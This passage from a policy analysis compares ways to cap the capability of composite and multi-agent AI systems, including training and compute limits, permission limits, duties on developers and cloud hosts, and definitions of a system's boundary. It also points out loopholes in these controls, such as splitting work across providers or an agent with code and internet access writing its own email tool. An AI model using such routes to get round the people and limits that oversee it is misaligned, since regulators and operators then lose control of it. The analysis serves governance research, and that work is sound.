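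*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, has much lower limits, but they apply to training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For existing models, it would ban further training above 10²³ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the treaty.

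The draft defines AI as "a computational system" and bans superintelligence in any form, so its purpose extends to composites, but its numerical limits do not cover them. It defines a training run as one that changes a model's parameters, and its restrictions on frontier methods do not apply to techniques, such as prompting, that leave the parameters unchanged. AlphaEvolve's search and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting of its own scaffold would therefore not count as training. Scher and colleagues deliberately focused on training. They say that controls on running models would be more invasive, and would become necessary if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. They also warn that the trend towards using more computing when models run could weaken their plan.

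Under Karnofsky's assumption, even the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could run about 160 human-level copies.

Each type of resource limit has its own weakness. An operator can compensate for a limit on speed by running the system for longer. A limit on total computing still allows an operator who can afford enough hardware to finish quickly. Limiting running time achieves little if each session can continue from notes saved in the last one. Copies are hard to count because one set of weights on a server can serve thousands of conversations at once, and a single agent can play many roles in turn. Operations are the best unit, but better software achieves more with each one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to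 about 4 × 10²⁴ within five years to hold capability constant.

### Limiting permissions and tools

A regulator could also limit what a system may do. In Kim and colleagues' notation, 𝒜 is the set of actions open to one agent. The rule would pool these sets for all the agents in a system and prohibit certain combinations, such as access to both customer records and outside email, as in the bank example.

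*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, offers a way to write such lists. Its framework sorts agent systems partly by what they can do without supervision, such as running code, making payments or publishing official statements. Systems that can do more would face stricter controls. Khoo, Foo and Lee prefer to list actions rather than tools because tools change quickly and overlap. For example, several search services do the same job, and one connection to GitHub allows many different actions.

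This rule is the easiest of the five to test. An examiner can read the configuration, then try forbidden actions and see whether the software blocks them. The main loophole is that some permissions include many others. An agent that can run code and reach the internet can write its own email program, so a ban on email tools would not stop it from sending email. A user can also carry out a forbidden step by hand, for example by pasting the system's text into a message.

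A permission limit hardly restricts what a system can work out. The thousand mathematicians, for example, need permission only to run code and submit proofs. A system under such a limit would still be able to design a cyberattack, though the limit could stop it from launching one without a person's help.

That may be enough for people who worry mainly about control. Aguirre favours composite systems in which people can monitor how the parts work together. He writes that no part would be close to general AI, and only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. He would accept a system that exceeds its parts as long as people remain firmly in charge of it, so he objects to the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy. He would impose the strictest liability on systems with all three, and lighter rules on those that are weak, narrow or passive.

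### Making developers and hosts responsible

The last approach would require every company above a certain size to keep all the systems it builds, runs or hosts within a limit, keep records that show this, and let auditors check them. It doesn't set the limit itself, so it would have to be used with one of the other rules.

Goemans and colleagues describe four layers of governance beyond the model. *System governance* applies to providers of unusually capable systems. *Agent governance* covers what people delegate to agents and how agents interact, through measures such as access limits and a unique identity for each agent. *Entity governance*, which they trace to a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, regulates the companies that develop and deploy AI, including their internal rules, safety staff and incentives. It could require a company to review, before release, any scaffold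 that unlocks unexpected abilities. *Cloud governance* works through the companies that rent out computers.

A company cannot escape entity rules by reclassifying a product or changing its scaffold. Goemans and colleagues list three drawbacks: the rules do little about open models and loosely organised development, licences can protect established companies from competitors, and compliance can turn into paperwork. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticise the state laws because they may miss very capable agents from small firms.

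A cloud provider could check who its customers are, scan their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing. Goemans and colleagues think these methods work best together. Suppose a provider has a million customers, ten of whom are misusing AI, and a scanner catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.1% of innocent customers. Staff would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent customers to find nine culprits. Now suppose 90% of culprits and 1% of innocent customers also show a spike in computing. If staff investigated only the flagged customers with a spike, they would find about eight culprits among 18 customers. This assumes the two signals are independent.

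Scanning content raises serious privacy problems, and Goemans and colleagues say nobody has studied in depth whether it would be legal or affordable. Measuring computation is less intrusive. A cloud provider already bills customers for the computers they use, so it could apply a resource limit without reading their content. However, a customer could evade the limit by dividing a large job among several providers.

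### Four cases

The table applies each rule to a trivial system, a very large one, one with two owners and one whose owner nobody can identify.

| Rule | One model with a calculator | 10,000 copies with a proof checker | Agents of two firms trading through an interface | An open-weight model in a stranger's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference scaffold plus margin** | Works well: the test can include a calculator | Misses much of the gain unless the margin is very large | Tests each model but not the trading | Works only if the margin was right before release |
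| **Test of each deployed system** | Works, but is hardly worth the cost | Accurate but very expensive | Each firm may pass while nobody tests the pair | The stranger never applies for a test |
| **Resource limit** | Allows it | Aguirre's limit allows it; a much lower one would not | Depends on whether the two firms' computing counts together | Applies only to large or rented computers |
| **Limit on permissions and tools** | Allows it | Little effect, since it needs few permissions | Works well if the interface blocks forbidden actions | The stranger chooses the permissions |
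| **Duty on developer or host** | Easy to apply | Works well, since few organisations can run it | Can bind both firms and the interface's owner | Can bind the original developer and any host |

The calculator is a check against rules that are too strict, since a human accountant may use one too.

A small test can badly underestimate the system of 10,000 copies. Suppose a model proves a certain theorem on one attempt in 10,000. With a perfect checker, a reference test with 100 copies would find the proof about 1% of the time, while the full system would find it 63% of the time. A margin in points would not fix this, because the examiner would see almost no successes to extrapolate from. A limit on the number of attempts would be more direct, and the host could enforce it.

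For the two trading firms, the best place to intervene is the interface, because both firms have to send their orders through it and neither can inspect the other's agent. The interface's owner could limit the size and speed of trades, keep a shared log, and require each agent to have a registered identity.

The stranger who runs an open model is the hardest case for every rule. A regulator can best act before the model is released, and afterwards can act only if the stranger rents computers. Under Aguirre's starting limits, a home computer running an open model would be far too small to notice.

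### Where a system ends

Most of these rules assume that the examiner knows what belongs to the system. The sources draw the boundary in different ways.

Scher and colleagues use a physical definition, in which chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on a task. Inspectors can see such a cluster, but they learn little from it about which outside tools and services a system uses.

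Aguirre defines a system's boundary causally, counting every computation that could have changed an output if its result had been different, including the training of every network involved. This closes many loopholes. For example, a company could not get under the cap by running half its agents through another firm's service, because their work would still have affected the output. But the definition can also count too much. If a small model reads a web page that a much larger model wrote, the larger model's training is added to the small model's total, which could put even a student's homework assistant over the cap.

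*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses an even broader definition. It treats agents as part of the same multi-agent system if one can affect what another does or what information it has, whether through messages or a shared file. This definition is useful for finding risks but would be unworkable for a cap, because two companies' agents that edited the same spreadsheet would count as one system.

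A boundary based on control seems more practical. The system would include everything that one operator can start, stop or change, along with any outside service it calls automatically. A search engine would count as one of the system's tools in the test, but its owner would not be treated as part of the operator's company. Firms under common ownership, or with an agreement to run their agents as one, would count as a single operator. This rule would miss groups of agents that nobody coordinates, but every system it covered would have an operator who could comply.

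### Whether the people count

Aguirre stops tracing computation back wherever a person has made a significant change to the input. He also leaves out trial models that a person judged and discarded. These exceptions keep the count from extending back through all of human history, but they create an obvious way to cheat. A company could have one group of agents write a plan, pay an employee to rewrite a few paragraphs and give the result to a second group. If the rewriting counts as significant, the first group's computation is left out of the total.

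Counting every user as part of the system would be worse. Suppose a mathematician solves 80 problems out of 100 and an AI assistant solves 40 alone, but together they solve 85. Under a cap of 80, the pair would exceed the cap, and the mathematician would have to use a less helpful assistant. Almost any good tool would break a cap set at the level of a skilled human if a skilled human used it.

It makes more sense to count the people a system directs as part of it, but not the people who direct the system. A chemist's skill is part of what the system can do if an agent hires the chemist to run its experiments, but not if the chemist asks the agent for advice.

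Staff sometimes do work that an orchestrator could do. During the Navier–Stokes run, for example, OpenAI's staff chose where to send agents and passed ideas between groups. The examiner could account for this by testing a system with the same staff support it will have in use. A company could then exclude its staff from the test only if they won't help run the system afterward.

### When nobody owns the whole

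Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by who can govern them. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as the two trading firms would if the interface had enforceable terms. In *open environments*, agents meet on the internet with no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary. An organisation has less power to prevent failures in each category than in the one before, because more of the system belongs to others.

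Most systems today belong to the first group. Reid and colleagues spoke to Australian companies and found that few deliberately connected several agents, except in coding products where one agent starts others. A rule for single operators would cover most current systems, but it would cover less if firms began to connect their agents.

Gardhouse and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility a "many-hands problem". The model's developer does not know how customers will use it, the customer does not know how the model works, and the maker of an important tool may have no duties under the AI Act. They suggest that companies' existing reports should go to one central body, such as the EU's AI Office, so that it can see the whole chain.

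Liability could give companies a reason to examine the whole system. Aguirre proposes joint and several liability for the most dangerous systems, under which a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. If two firms' agents and an interface together caused $10 million of damage, the victim could collect it all from the interface's owner, who would then have to recover a share from the firms. Each company would therefore have a strong incentive to check its partners before connecting to them. But courts act after the harm, and the method fails if the losses are larger than anyone can pay or the other parties are anonymous.

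### What regulators could enforce now

Testing models in a reference scaffold is the most practical rule today, because the Code of Practice already includes most of it. Lawmakers would have to add a numerical limit and make it binding, and examiners would still have to choose a margin.

Duties on large companies are also practical, since California and New York have already written laws of this kind. Those laws could also require companies to report any run that uses more than a certain amount of computing, including internal runs. That would cover a project like OpenAI's 10,000 agents, which a test of the released model would miss.

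A limit on computation is feasible for the largest systems. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed, and Scher and colleagues think data centres of that size are hard to hide. They think intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A limit low enough to keep systems near human level might therefore be too low to enforce.

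Scher and colleagues disagree with Aguirre about how soon chips could enforce a limit by themselves. Aguirre says current chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass today's security, and cite an estimate that developing chips that could resist a determined government would take two to five years. Until then, they would send inspectors. Both could be right, because a company that wants to keep its licence is much easier to supervise than a state that is trying to cheat.

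Any organisation can already use permission limits, and a regulator could require them for particular uses, such as trading or handling hospital records. The limits need constant monitoring because an operator can change a permission in seconds.

The AI Office could not test every deployed system. It had 125 employees in late 2025, and their work covers far more than AI safety. METR, which evaluates a much narrower set of risks, had about 30. The office also pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. The office could perhaps test a few of the largest systems each year if their operators had to register them.

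None of these rules would reliably stop someone with an open model and a few chips. Goemans and colleagues recommend preparing for such cases by making the harm harder to cause. For example, the US government's AI plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. These suppliers can refuse to make a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a person, a model or a large group of agents designed it.
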